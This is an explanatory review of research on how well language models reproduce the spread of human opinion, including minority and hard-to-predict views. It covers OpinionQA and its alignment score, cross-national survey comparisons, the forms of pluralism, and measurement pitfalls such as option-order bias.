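# How well AI models represent the range of human opinion, including minority and hard-to-predict views

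## What it means for a model to represent a population's opinions

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text by giving a probability to each possible next word or word fragment and choosing among them. Some of the questions people ask them have no agreed answer, such as whether the government should raise the minimum wage or whether a city should close more streets to cars. Researchers study how well the models represent human opinion by comparing their answers to such questions with people's answers, usually from opinion polls.

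The comparison matters both when a user asks a model an opinion question and when someone asks a model what a population or a particular person thinks. The polling company Gallup, for instance, is testing the second use by comparing simulated answers with those of its human panel. Gallup judged its early estimates for the general population close enough to justify continuing.

### Opinion distributions, and two ways of getting one from a model

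An opinion distribution is the share of a group, or of a model's probability, that falls on each answer to a question. If 80 of 100 people agree with a policy and 20 disagree, the group's distribution is (0.8, 0.2). A common way to compare two distributions is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares for each answer. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. A model that puts all its probability on "agree" is 0.2 away from this group, because one fifth of its probability would have to move to "disagree" to match.

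A researcher can get a distribution from a model by reading the probabilities it assigns to each answer, or by asking it to write out percentages for the group. The two should agree but often don't. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) told models which group to simulate and measured both. GPT-4's written percentages were 0.229 away from the human distributions on average. Its answer probabilities were 0.550 away, farther than an even spread over the options (0.363).

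Newer models show the same gap. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, asked three of them to predict how people in particular countries would answer the World Values Survey, a cross-national poll. On 37% of the questions, the answer to which a model assigned the highest percentage in writing was not the answer it was most likely to give. A simpler test found a gap even when the model was told the correct probability. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, told a small model that a coin lands heads 0.5% of the time and asked for a flip. The model gave heads a probability of 67.8%. So a model may describe a population's opinions fairly well and still give a lopsided set of answers when it responds as a member of that population.

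Which of the two a model does better depends partly on how far its developers have taken its training. A base model is a language model that has learned only to predict text. Post-training is the later stage that turns it into an assistant: developers have the model imitate good responses to instructions, then typically collect people's judgments about which of two responses is better and push the model toward the sort that wins. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, gave a reason to expect trouble at this point. If a question turns up many times in the training text with different replies, a model predicts best when its probabilities match how often each reply occurs. Training on preferences has no such pull toward proportion. (The proportions in the text are those of people who write on the internet, so a base model has no guarantee of matching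 the general public either.)

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of getting a population's opinions from a model, using three base models, their post-trained versions, and 59 questions on the economy from a Pew Research Center poll. In emulation, the model repeatedly answers each question as if it were one participant, and the researchers count the answers. In estimation, they ask the model for the percentages directly. For the largest pair, post-training moved the emulated answers further from the human distribution, from a distance of 0.274 to 0.427, but moved the estimates closer, from 0.223 to 0.185. The other pairs showed much the same pattern, except that post-training did not clearly improve the smallest model's estimates.

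The base models did better at emulation than the models they were compared with, but they beat an even spread over the options, which scores 0.271 on this measure, in only 11 of 21 comparisons. They beat it in 20 of 21 on a measure that gives credit for choosing a neighboring answer. It is unknown whether the pattern holds for the strongest current models, because their developers do not release the base versions.

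### Three kinds of people a model can miss

"Minority" can mean several things here, and a model that serves one kind of minority well may fail another.

A demographic minority is a group that makes up a small share of the population, defined by a trait such as age, religion or ethnicity. An opinion minority is made up of the people who give a less common answer to a question, whatever demographic group they belong to. Other people's answers are hard to predict from the answers of others. In *Whom to Query for What*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) call these people high-sensitivity respondents. A respondent's sensitivity is how much more accurately a system predicts that person's answers after asking them some questions than it does from other people's answers alone. The term does not refer to how delicate a topic is, so a questionnaire about parking fees could have more high-sensitivity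 respondents than one about abortion.

A population's demographic minority and its opinion minority can be mostly different people. For example, if 10 of 100 people belong to group M, the other 90 belong to group J, and 80% of each group agree with some policy, then 2 people from M and 18 from J disagree with it.

| | Agree | Disagree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group M | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Group J | 72 | 18 | 90 |
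| Everyone | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Suppose a model predicts each person's answer by giving the most common answer in that person's group. It predicts "agree" for all 100 people, which is right for 80 and wrong for all 20 dissenters, 18 of whom are in the majority group. An auditor who checks accuracy by group will find 80% for both M and J and may well conclude that the model treats the groups equally, which is true on this measure. Recruiting more members of M would not help much, since they dissent at the same one-in-five rate as everyone else.

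If 8 of the 10 people in M disagreed instead, the group would hold a distinct view, and a model that ignored group membership would wrongly predict most M members' answers. Even then, 18 of the 26 dissenters would come from J. Whether a demographic minority is also an opinion minority has to be checked for each question.

The group of high-sensitivity respondents overlaps with both categories but matches neither. Suppose some dissenters live on a street where nearly everybody opposes the policy. They hold the less common view in the population, but a system that has their neighbors' answers can predict theirs and may not need to ask them. Someone on the same street who supports the policy holds the most common view in the population but is hard to predict. Ding and colleagues describe high-sensitivity people as atypical, weakly connected to others in the data, or difficult to predict with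 certainty.

Tests on real polls suggest that models misrepresent people in more than one of these ways at once. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a Pew Research Center report, found that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic subgroups and make some answers look nearly universal. In the 100-person example, that would mean inventing a gap between M and J and leaving out the dissenters in each. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that their post-trained models roughly doubled the real differences between groups, while the base models shrank them to about 70% of their true size. In a companion piece, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) reported that simulated surveys were especially error-prone for some subgroups, including Black adults and a group as large as Republicans.

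### Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

A developer who knows whose opinions a model might miss still has to decide what the model should do about them. Sorensen and colleagues described three aims a developer might have, and most later work uses the same names for these aims. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field by Wu and Bodhwani (2026), illustrates all three with the question of whether a city should expand car-free streets. Residents might be split, with 50% wanting a broad expansion, 30% wanting an expansion with exemptions, and 20% wanting to keep the access that drivers have now.

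Overton pluralism is the goal of setting out the range of reasonable views in a single response. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political science term for the ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Such a response would present all three positions on the streets and people's reasons for each. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it.

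Steerable pluralism is the aim that a model can faithfully take on a given perspective when asked. If a user says that access for people with limited mobility comes first, the model should reason from that priority throughout, probably arriving at exemptions for some vehicles. It would fail if it mentioned disabled residents and then made the usual case for a broad expansion.

Distributional pluralism is the aim that a model's answers occur in the same proportions as a population's. If 50% of the population favors a broad expansion, 30% favors exemptions and 20% favors the present rules, a model asked a thousand times should give those answers about 500, 300 and 200 times. Each response can be one-sided as long as the overall proportions match.

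A model that works as intended can meet one of these aims and fail another. The model that gives the three answers 500, 300 and 200 times matches the city perfectly, but it fails the Overton test because each user sees only one view. A model that lists all three positions every time passes that test, but its answers don't reproduce the 50–30–20 split and may suggest that the positions have equal support. Sorensen and colleagues noted this risk of false balance and suggested that the response state how much support each view has, which would fix much of the problem if the figures are accurate.

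Steering, meaning how well a model takes a viewpoint on request, is separate from its default answers. A model might argue for a broad expansion by default and still make an excellent case for the drivers when asked. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, compare this to an assistant that suggests recipes with meat until it learns that the user is vegan. They point out that neither a narrow default nor poor steering implies the other. But training can harm both. When they trained models toward one side of a disagreement over values, that side came to dominate the default answers, and the models became worse at taking the other side when told to.

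Without more information about individuals, matching a population's distribution of opinions can make a model worse at predicting what each person thinks. In the 100-person example, a model aiming for distributional pluralism could match the overall distribution exactly by predicting "disagree" for 20 people picked at random. On average, it would be right about only 4of the 20 dissenters and 64 of the 80 who agree, or 68 people in total. The model that predicted "agree" for everyone was right about 80.

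None of the three aims is always desirable. A company will not want its customer-service bot to vary its answers in proportion to public opinion. Distributional pluralism also reproduces common harmful views unless someone sets limits on which views are acceptable. Overton pluralism needs someone to decide which views are reasonable, and steerable pluralism needs someone to decide which perspectives a model may adopt. Steering by a broad label such as nationality can also stereotype the people it describes.

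### Whose preferences define success

Wu and Bodhwani argue that any claim of pluralism must state, in addition to its aim, "whose preferences define success", whether those of a whole population, a country or region that the evaluation singles out, or a subgroup within it. These are different targets even when the figures come from the same poll.

They show why with a hypothetical case. Two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, and 80% of the first group and 20% of the second say yes. A model gets the groups backwards, giving 20% for the first and 80% for the second. Across the whole population, both the people and the model come out at 50% yes, so the total variation distance between them is zero. Within each group, it is 0.6. The model matches the population as a whole but would badly mislead anyone who relied on it to learn what either group thinks.

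Narrowing the reference to a subgroup helps with that problem, but the measure can still miss the loss of minority views within the subgroup. In another of Wu and Bodhwani's examples, members of a subgroup split 70%, 20% and 10% over three answers, and the model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The distance is only 0.1, even though the model leaves out an answer that one in ten members gave. They therefore recommend reporting separately whether the model predicts 0% for any answer that people actually gave.

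Only 29 of the 70 works they reviewed met their standard of naming both an aim and a human reference grounded in data. Those 29 mostly tested steerable or distributional pluralism. Only four tested Overton pluralism, all of them against a whole population, so the review found no work on whether a model covers the range of views inside a particular country or subgroup. The count depends on their search and criteria, but the gap matters because a single "group view" leaves out the dissenters within a group.

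Pollsters can usually choose a reference easily because a poll has a target population from the start, but a general-purpose chatbot has none. Sorensen and colleagues asked whose distribution a system like ChatGPT should match and left the question open.

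## How OpinionQA compares a model's answers with those of social groups

OpinionQA is a dataset for comparing a language model's opinion distribution with those of the American public and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats, Hindus and people aged 65 or over. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues built it for *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) from opinion polls, which provided carefully worded questions that thousands of people had already answered. Researchers still use the dataset and its scoring formula, though the models in the original study are long out of date.

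### The questions and the human answers

The questions come from the American Trends Panel, a group of about 10,000 people whom Pew Research Center pays to answer surveys. Pew recruits them by writing to randomly chosen addresses, and makes sure households without internet access can take part. Santurkar and colleagues took 15 of the panel's polls from 2017 to 2021, on subjects such as guns, privacy, family life and driverless vehicles. Between about 2,500 and 10,200 people answered each poll. The team rewrote questions that relied on an earlier question to make sense on their own, and dropped those whose wording depended on the respondent's previous answer. That left 1,498 multiple-choice questions, which the team sorted into 23 broad topics.

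The human opinion distributions use weights that Pew assigns to each respondent. Some kinds of people are less likely to join a panel or finish a survey, so Pew gives more weight to respondents from groups that are underrepresented in the sample. For example, if two people with a weight of 1 say yes and one person with a weight of 2 says no, the distribution is 50% yes and 50% no.

For each question, the team calculated the distribution of answers among all respondents and within each of the 60 groups. Twelve traits define the groups: region, sex, age, education, race, citizenship, marital status, religion, religious attendance, political party, income and ideology. The groups don't combine traits, so there is one for Black respondents and one for respondents over 65, but none for Black respondents over 65.

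### Getting a distribution from the model

The researchers give the model a question, a list of lettered options, and the word "Answer:". They then record the probability that its next output is A, B, C and so on.

Santurkar and colleagues illustrate this with a question about how much the ease of legally obtaining guns contributes to gun violence, which they put to OpenAI's text-davinci-003 after a line telling it to answer as a Democrat. The software returns the natural logarithm of each probability:

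| Option | Log probability | Share after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| A great deal | −0.6 | 55% |
| A fair amount | −0.8 | 45% |
| Not too much | −13.4 | almost 0 |
| Not at all | −14.8 | almost 0 |

Raising *e* to the power of each logarithm turns it back into a probability, and dividing each probability by their total makes the four shares add up to 100%. The last two options together get about two millionths of the total.

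The benchmark calculates a model's "opinion" only from the probability given to the lettered options, and ignores any given to words that aren't answers. The rescaling matters more for some models than for others. For some, the lettered options received as little as about 30% of the probability on average.

Most questions also offer "Refused" as an option. Because it doesn't fit on a scale from "a great deal" to "not at all", the team left it out of the distributions, rescaled the rest, and compared refusals separately. People refused 1.5% of the time. The three text-davinci models were close to that, putting 2% to 4% of their probability on refusing, while the other six put 13% to 21%. Training did not produce many refusals in this format, even though developers often train assistants to avoid taking sides on contentious issues.

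### The alignment score

Most of the questions have ordered answers, so a good measure should take into account how far apart two answers are in that order. Total variation distance ignores the order. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" and one that always answers "not at all" are both at the maximum distance of 1 from the group, even though "a fair amount" is much closer to what the group thinks.

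OpinionQA therefore uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. The options get the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the work is the share of probability moved multiplied by the number of steps it moves. For a question with N options, not counting refusal, the largest possible distance is N − 1, when everything has to move from one end of the scale to the other. The score for a question is

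1 − (Wasserstein distance) / (N − 1)

and the alignment score is the average of this over all the questions. It runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match.

Suppose a group's answers split 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 over four ordered options, and a model puts all its probability on the third. To make the group's distribution match the model's, the 0.4 on the first option has to move two steps, which adds 0.8 to the distance. The 0.3 on the second option and the 0.1 on the fourth each move one step, adding 0.3 and 0.1, and the 0.2 on the third doesn't move. The distance is 1.2, and the score is 1 − 1.2/3 = 0.6.

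The table shows how the same group would score against other models.

| Where the model puts its probability | Wasserstein distance | Alignment score | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the first option | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| All on the second | 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.7 |
| All on the third | 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.8 |
| All on the fourth | 2.0 | 0.33 | 0.9 |
| One quarter on each | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.2 |

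Among models that always give one answer, the one that picks the first option, the group's most common answer, does best on total variation. The one that picks the second option gets the best alignment score, because that option is nearer the middle of the group's opinions. A model that spreads its probability evenly across the options does better than any of these on both measures, although an even spread is no evidence that the model has learned anything about the group.

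Some questions list a middle option, such as "neither good nor bad", last. OpinionQA gives that option the average of the other options' numbers, so "very good", "very bad" and "neither good nor bad" become 1, 2 and 1.5.

### Representativeness, steerability and consistency

Santurkar and colleagues use the score to measure three things. One is representativeness, the alignment score between a model's answers when given only the questions and the answers of the whole public or of one group. No model can score 1 with every group, because a single distribution of answers can't match groups that disagree, such as Democrats and Republicans on guns.

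Steerability is how well a model matches a group's opinion distribution when told to answer as that group. The team tested it with 22 of the groups on 500 questions where those groups often disagree, using three kinds of prompt to tell the model which group to represent. The first includes Pew's own question about, say, party, with "Democrat" already filled in as the answer. The second includes a short self-description ("In politics today, I consider myself a Democrat"). The third instructs the model to answer as if it were a Democrat. For each question, the steerability score uses the prompt that brought the model closest to the group's real answers. This favors the models, because someone without the poll results couldn't know which prompt to pick.

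Consistency measures whether a model's answers are closest to those of the same group across topics. The team finds the group that the model matches best overall, for instance liberals among the five ideological groups, and then calculates the share of topics on which it also matches that group best. A model that is closest to liberals overall, but on only 14 of 23 topics, would score 0.61 for ideology. The published figure averages these scores across traits.

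High scores on these measures are not always good. A perfect match with human opinion would reproduce harmful views, and a model that takes on any group's views on request could create echo chambers. Santurkar and colleagues present OpinionQA as a probe that helps developers and users notice failures of representation, "not as a benchmark that should be indiscriminately optimized".

### Results for nine models in 2023

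The study covered nine models. Four were base models: OpenAI's ada and davinci, and AI21 Labs' j1-grande and j1-jumbo. The other five had some form of post-training: OpenAI's text-ada-001, text-davinci-001, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, and AI21's j1-grande-v2-beta.

None of the models represented the American public well. The opinions of each of the 60 groups were closer to the whole public's than any model's were. By the alignment score, most models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change.

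OpenAI's post-trained models did worse than its base models, and the groups they matched best were different. The base models were closest to people with low incomes and moderate views. The post-trained ones were relatively closer to people who were liberal, well educated and well off. The scores for davinci and text-davinci-003 show the change:

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Difference |
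|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |
| Less than high school | 0.801 | 0.684 | −0.117 |
| Postgraduate | 0.775 | 0.716 | −0.059 |

Text-davinci-003 matched every group less well than davinci did, including liberals, though the drop was smallest for them. People often summarize this result as a move toward liberals, which leaves out the overall decline. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of post-training, because OpenAI built text-davinci-003 from a different base model. AI21's post-trained model showed no such shift and behaved much like the base models, so post-training doesn't always cause this change.

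One reason for the lower scores is that text-davinci-003 usually put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. To see whose opinion this option reflected, the researchers made an exaggerated version of each political group, in which everyone gives the group's most common answer. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003 resembled the exaggerated liberals and moderates more than the real ones. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. A study that compared only the most common answers would have found the model highly representative of Democrats, even though it left out the many who disagree with their party's usual position.

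The study also names groups that all nine models matched poorly, including people aged 65 or over, widowed people and Mormons. According to OpenAI's published description, almost none of the workers who supplied feedback for an earlier model were over 65, which may partly explain the result for its post-trained models. It can't explain the larger age gap in the base models. The base model davinci scored 0.770 with people over 65 and 0.795 with people under 30, while the post-trained text-davinci-003 scored 0.698 and 0.700. Orthodox Christians scored lower than Mormons with most of the models, so the groups the study names aren't the worst matched in the data.

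When the researchers shuffled the order of the answer options, some models' scores fell by about 0.05, which is more than many of the differences between groups. A model's scores for different groups mostly fell together, so the broad pattern stayed the same, but some details changed. For example, text-davinci-003's gap between the youngest and oldest respondents grew from 0.002 to 0.017.

Steering moved eight of the nine models, all except ada, somewhat closer to the groups they were told to represent. But scores tended to rise by a similar amount for every group, so the gaps between groups remained. For example, steered answers from j1-grande-v2-beta scored 0.88 for people who hadn't finished high school and 0.81 for atheists. The model text-davinci-002 had the most even scores, from 0.80 to 0.83 across the 22 groups.

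Even these modest gains may overstate how much the models used the information about the group. In a separate check on the same 500 questions, simply adding an instruction to read the question carefully and select one option, with no mention of any group, raised davinci's score with the whole public from 0.79 to 0.84. Some of the benefit of steering may therefore have come from having any introduction at all, and some from counting only the best of three prompts.

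Consistency scores ranged from 0.39 for text-ada-001 to 0.62 for ada. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 leaned liberal overall but were closest to conservatives on religion. A label such as "liberal model" therefore leaves out a good deal of variation between topics.

### Beyond the United States

OpinionQA is in English and covers only the United States. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to other countries with a dataset called GlobalOpinionQA. It has 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. The paper's similarity score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, which ignores the order of the answer options, so its values aren't comparable with OpinionQA's.

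"Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models" tested one model, an assistant that Anthropic had trained with human feedback and a written set of principles. When the prompt didn't name a country, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Like text-davinci-003, it also tended to put most of its probability on a single answer. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%. In the surveys, 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy.

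The researchers then asked the model how someone from a particular country would respond. Its answers moved toward that country's, but sometimes overshot by a wide margin. About 31% of Russians say that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer 0.8% of the time by default and 73.9% of the time when asked to respond as a Russian. It gave "morally acceptable", the answer of 42% of Russians, only 0.5% of the time. The prompt changed which answer the model favored, but its answers were still heavily concentrated on one option.

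In the AAAI conference paper *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) used 144 World Values Survey questions and data from 66 countries and regions. They kept OpinionQA's alignment score, but instead of reading the probabilities of the options, they showed the models five examples of the format and had them write out percentages. Of the eight models they tested, GPT-5 had the highest average score across countries, 0.862. The eight also included DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model.

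DeepSeek-R1's answers were closest to those of people in the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895), and furthest from those in Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788). They were not especially close to those in China. The raw scores can mislead because some countries hold opinions near the world average and are easy to match. To allow for this, Liu and colleagues calculated how well the average of all countries' answers would match each country. DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as this average for the United States and better for some other rich countries, but worse for most of the world. It also did worse than the average for Chile, despite Chile's having the second-highest raw score.

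The two studies had different results on whether asking in a country's own language helps. Durmus and colleagues translated their questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, but the answers did not move closer to those of people who speak these languages. When asked in Russian, the model still gave answers closer to Americans' than to Russians'. Liu and colleagues tried eight languages and found an improvement in over 82% of 240 comparisons. For China, the average score across the eight models rose from 0.812 with English prompts to 0.837 with Chinese ones. Telling the models in English to answer as a Chinese person worked about as well (0.836), and combining this instruction with Chinese prompts worked better (0.859).

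Differences in method could explain this. Durmus and colleagues tested a single older model, had it translate the questions, and read its answer probabilities. Liu and colleagues used the survey's official translations and asked for percentages. Working in Chinese may well make a model better at estimating Chinese opinion without making its own answers resemble those of Chinese respondents.

Liu and colleagues also compared GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 with older rounds of the survey, using 75 questions that appeared in all of the last three rounds. Both models were closer to people's answers from 2017–2022 than to those from 2005–2009 or 2010–2014. The test included only countries whose answers the models already matched about as well as the world average did, so it gives little evidence about countries like Egypt or Myanmar.

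### OpinionQA results for newer models

Scores from later studies don't form a single trend, because researchers use different parts of the dataset and get answers in different ways. Some studies, such as *Graph-Based Alternatives to LLMs for Human Simulation* (2025), treat the 500 contentious questions as the whole of OpinionQA. Others use a single poll. *Necessary for What?* (2026), for example, gives the 2019 poll on economic inequality to models as recent as GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5.

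How a model gives its answers now matters at least as much as which model it is. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) applied the alignment score to 38 OpinionQA questions. Claude 3.5 scored 0.917 when it was asked for percentages, and 0.725 when it was asked the same questions five times and its answers were counted. The averages for the five models in the paper's main results were 0.835 and 0.725. Five answers give a coarse distribution, which explains some of the shortfall. The scores also come from a test set of only about a tenth of the questions. Telling the models which group to answer for changed both averages by no more than 0.002.

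The same contrast appears in newer models. Grief-Albert and colleagues, whose questions came from the inequality poll, also tested Claude Opus 4.6. Its written estimates had an average Wasserstein distance of 0.267 from the human answers, which would be a score of about 0.91 on OpinionQA's scale. The simulated answers of their largest post-trained open model would score about 0.79, slightly below the 0.81 or so for an even spread over the options. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), GPT-6-sol played a range of American characters, and on three of five Pew questions, 97% to 100% of them gave the same answer. Newer models are evidently much better at describing American opinion, but some still concentrate their answers when they respond as individuals.

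The political lean has also lasted. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) used OpinionQA to test GPT-4.1 and found a lean of 0.05 toward Democrats. The difference between text-davinci-003's scores for Democrats and Republicans was 0.04. Further training on right-leaning material reduced GPT-4.1's lean to 0.01, and left-leaning material raised it to 0.07. *POW* (2025), an audit that didn't use OpinionQA, also found that most models take left-leaning and socially liberal positions by default. Later models tend to do so more strongly, although they will express a wider range of views than earlier ones.

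Developers often train assistants using scores from a reward model, a separate model trained to predict which responses people prefer. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, turned the scores that seven open reward models gave to each answer into opinion distributions and compared them with those of OpinionQA's groups. The reward models were closest to Southerners with less formal education, and they matched people with incomes under $30,000 relatively well. In this respect, they resembled the base models of 2023 more than the assistants that OpenAI had trained on human feedback. This result complicates the idea that human feedback pulls models toward the opinions of educated and wealthy people.

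The seven reward models differed a lot in how well they matched people overall, but the order of the groups, from best to worst matched, tended to be similar. The average correlation between these rankings was 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It was 0.91 for income groups and only 0.05 for citizens and non-citizens. Switching between these reward models may therefore change how closely the reward model matches the public without changing which income groups it matches best.

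The strongest recent models are fairly good at predicting how groups differ. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 on 382 cases in which a group's answers differed from the national figure by more than sampling noise. In 14% to 20% of these cases, the models predicted exactly the national figure. When they predicted a difference, they got its direction right 87% to 88% of the time. This tests what models know about groups, not whose views their own unprompted answers favor.

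## What a survey score can and cannot show about representation

An alignment score is an average, so a model can get a high score while leaving out a minority's views or mixing up which views people tend to hold together. A score of 0.85 therefore doesn't mean that the model represents 85% of a group's opinions. The score also depends on how researchers obtain the model's answers and on how well the survey measured what people think.

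### High scores that hide a minority

Suppose 80% of people answer yes to a question and 20% answer no. With only two options, OpinionQA's score is 1 minus the difference between the model's share of yes answers and the people's. A model that always answers yes scores 0.8, even though it never gives the minority's answer, while a model that splits its answers evenly scores only 0.7.

| Model's yes–no split | Alignment score |
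|---|---|
| 100–0 | 0.8 |
| 80–20 | 1.0 |
| 60–40 | 0.8 |
| 50–50 | 0.7 |

A model that never answers no and a model that answers no twice as often as people do can both score 0.8, so readers can't tell from the score alone which error a model made.

More generally, if a share *p* of people give the majority answer, a model that always gives that answer scores *p*, and a model that splits its answers evenly scores 1.5 − *p*. The one-answer model scores higher whenever the majority is larger than 75%. A benchmark will therefore favor models that drop the minority answer if most of its questions are lopsided, and models that spread their answers out if most are closely divided.

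A model can match a whole population while misrepresenting the groups within it, and comparing its scores across groups won't always reveal this. Suppose 90% of one group and 10% of another, equally large group say yes. A model that splits its answers 50–50 scores 1.0 with the population but 0.6 with each group. An auditor who checks whether the model favors one group will find equal scores, although the model's answers resemble neither group's.

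As long as the model's share of yes answers is between 10% and 90%, its scores with the two groups add up to 1.2, so raising its score with one group lowers its score with the other by the same amount. A model that matched the first group perfectly would score 0.2 with the second. Low scores can therefore result from disagreement between the groups, so it helps to know the best score that a single set of answers could get.

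### Matching questions without matching people

OpinionQA scores each question separately, so it doesn't test whether a model reproduces the combinations of views that real people hold. Suppose half of a population wants lower taxes and half wants more public spending, but few people want both:

| | More spending | No more spending | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower taxes | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| No tax cut | 40% | 10% | 50% |
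| Total | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A model that answers the two questions independently, with a 50–50 split on each, scores 1.0 on both and puts 25% of people in each of the four combinations of answers. But a politician who relied on it would think that 25% of voters want lower taxes and more spending, when the real figure is 10%. The 50–50 splits alone are consistent with any figure from 0% to 50%.

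A program can match the distribution of survey answers without a language model. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of simulated survey respondents, includes a baseline that draws each answer at random from the survey's own results for that question. Of the audit's simple baselines, this one is the best at matching the distribution of answers but the worst at matching the correlations between them.

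Real models also get combinations wrong when their overall figures are close. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option, on 20 two-option questions from the polls behind OpinionQA. Jev estimated that 61% of the public see men and women as similar in workplace abilities, and the survey figure was 63%. Among men who described themselves as having traditional values, Jev's estimate was 16%, while the real figure was 56%. For women with traditional values, it was 20% against 62%. The survey shows only a weak link between traditional values and this opinion, and Jev's estimates imply a very strong one. (This was among the largest errors in the study, which covers one model and a small selection of questions.)

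Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Marginal Distributions* that a method that better matches people's answers to single questions can be worse at matching how those answers are related. They had two versions of Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, answer 175 to 193 World Values Survey questions as each of ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. One version received a description of the group in its prompt. The other, OpinionGPT, had further training on Reddit posts from members of each group. OpinionGPT came closer to the answer distributions of eight of the ten groups.

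The researchers then calculated how strongly the groups' average answers to each pair of questions rose and fell together, and compared this pattern with the one in the human data. The correlation between the two patterns was 0.09 for OpinionGPT and 0.16 for the prompted model. The patterns from two random halves of the human data had a correlation of 0.999, so noise in the survey can't explain the low figures. Because the test uses group averages, it measures how views vary together across groups, which may differ from how they vary together across individuals.

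Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, trained a Qwen model on answers to the European Social Survey's questions about human values and tested it on countries that were not in the training data. They compared a system that learned each question separately with one that also learned from people's complete sets of answers. Both had an average error of 0.014 on single questions, measured as the divergence between the real and simulated distributions, so they would have looked equally good on a benchmark that scored questions one at a time. On combinations of answers to related questions, however, the first system had an error of 0.039 and the second had an error of 0.009.

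Simulated people can be more consistent in their views than real people. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reviews several recent studies that found this problem, including one where simulated philosophers' views on different questions were more strongly correlated than those of real philosophers. It also cites a finding that a standard statistical model, fitted to the human answers and their correlations, did as well as the best language models.

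### Option order and labels

The order of the options in a survey question can affect people's answers, and it can affect a model's too, often much more strongly. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau uses to collect facts about people's work, families and health insurance. The models tended to choose whichever answer had the label "A".

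One example in the paper asks whether a person has given birth in the past 12 months. With "yes" as option A and "no" as option B, the model gives A a probability of 0.82 and B 0.11. With the answers swapped, it gives A 0.80 and B 0.15. After rescaling the two probabilities to sum to 100%, the probability of "yes" is 88% in the original order and 16% in the swapped order. The average is 52%, even though most people answer no.

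When the researchers averaged over different orders in this way, the base models' answers were close to an even split on every question. Post-trained models' answers varied more but were still closer to an even split than to the census. GPT-4's answers were the most similar to people's, but even they were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions. Many of the differences between models also disappeared.

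This may explain why models seem to represent some groups better than others. On a yes-or-no question, a model that splits its answers evenly scores 0.95 with a group that splits 55–45 and 0.6 with one that splits 90–10, even if it contains no information about either group. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern in OpinionQA's polls. The base models of 2023 had best matched people with low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics, whose answers were the most evenly split in their categories. The models had matched people aged 65 or over and widowed people poorly, and these groups' answers were the least evenly split. The models' training data might still underrepresent older people, but the low scores for this group are weak evidence of it.

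The effect can also produce odd country rankings. When Liu and colleagues asked the open model OLMo 3.1 for percentages, Mongolia was the second-closest match among 66 countries and regions, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' survey answers happen to be split almost evenly among the options. When the researchers combined the written percentages with the model's answer probabilities, which are less even, Mongolia fell to tenth.

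A model that concentrates on one answer can score poorly with groups whose answers are spread out. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) tested GPT-3.5-Turbo while telling it which group to answer as. The more evenly people's answers were spread, the more groups the model failed to match, and on the most evenly divided questions it matched almost none. Anyone ranking groups by score should therefore check how concentrated the model's answers and each group's answers are before concluding that the model favors any group's views.

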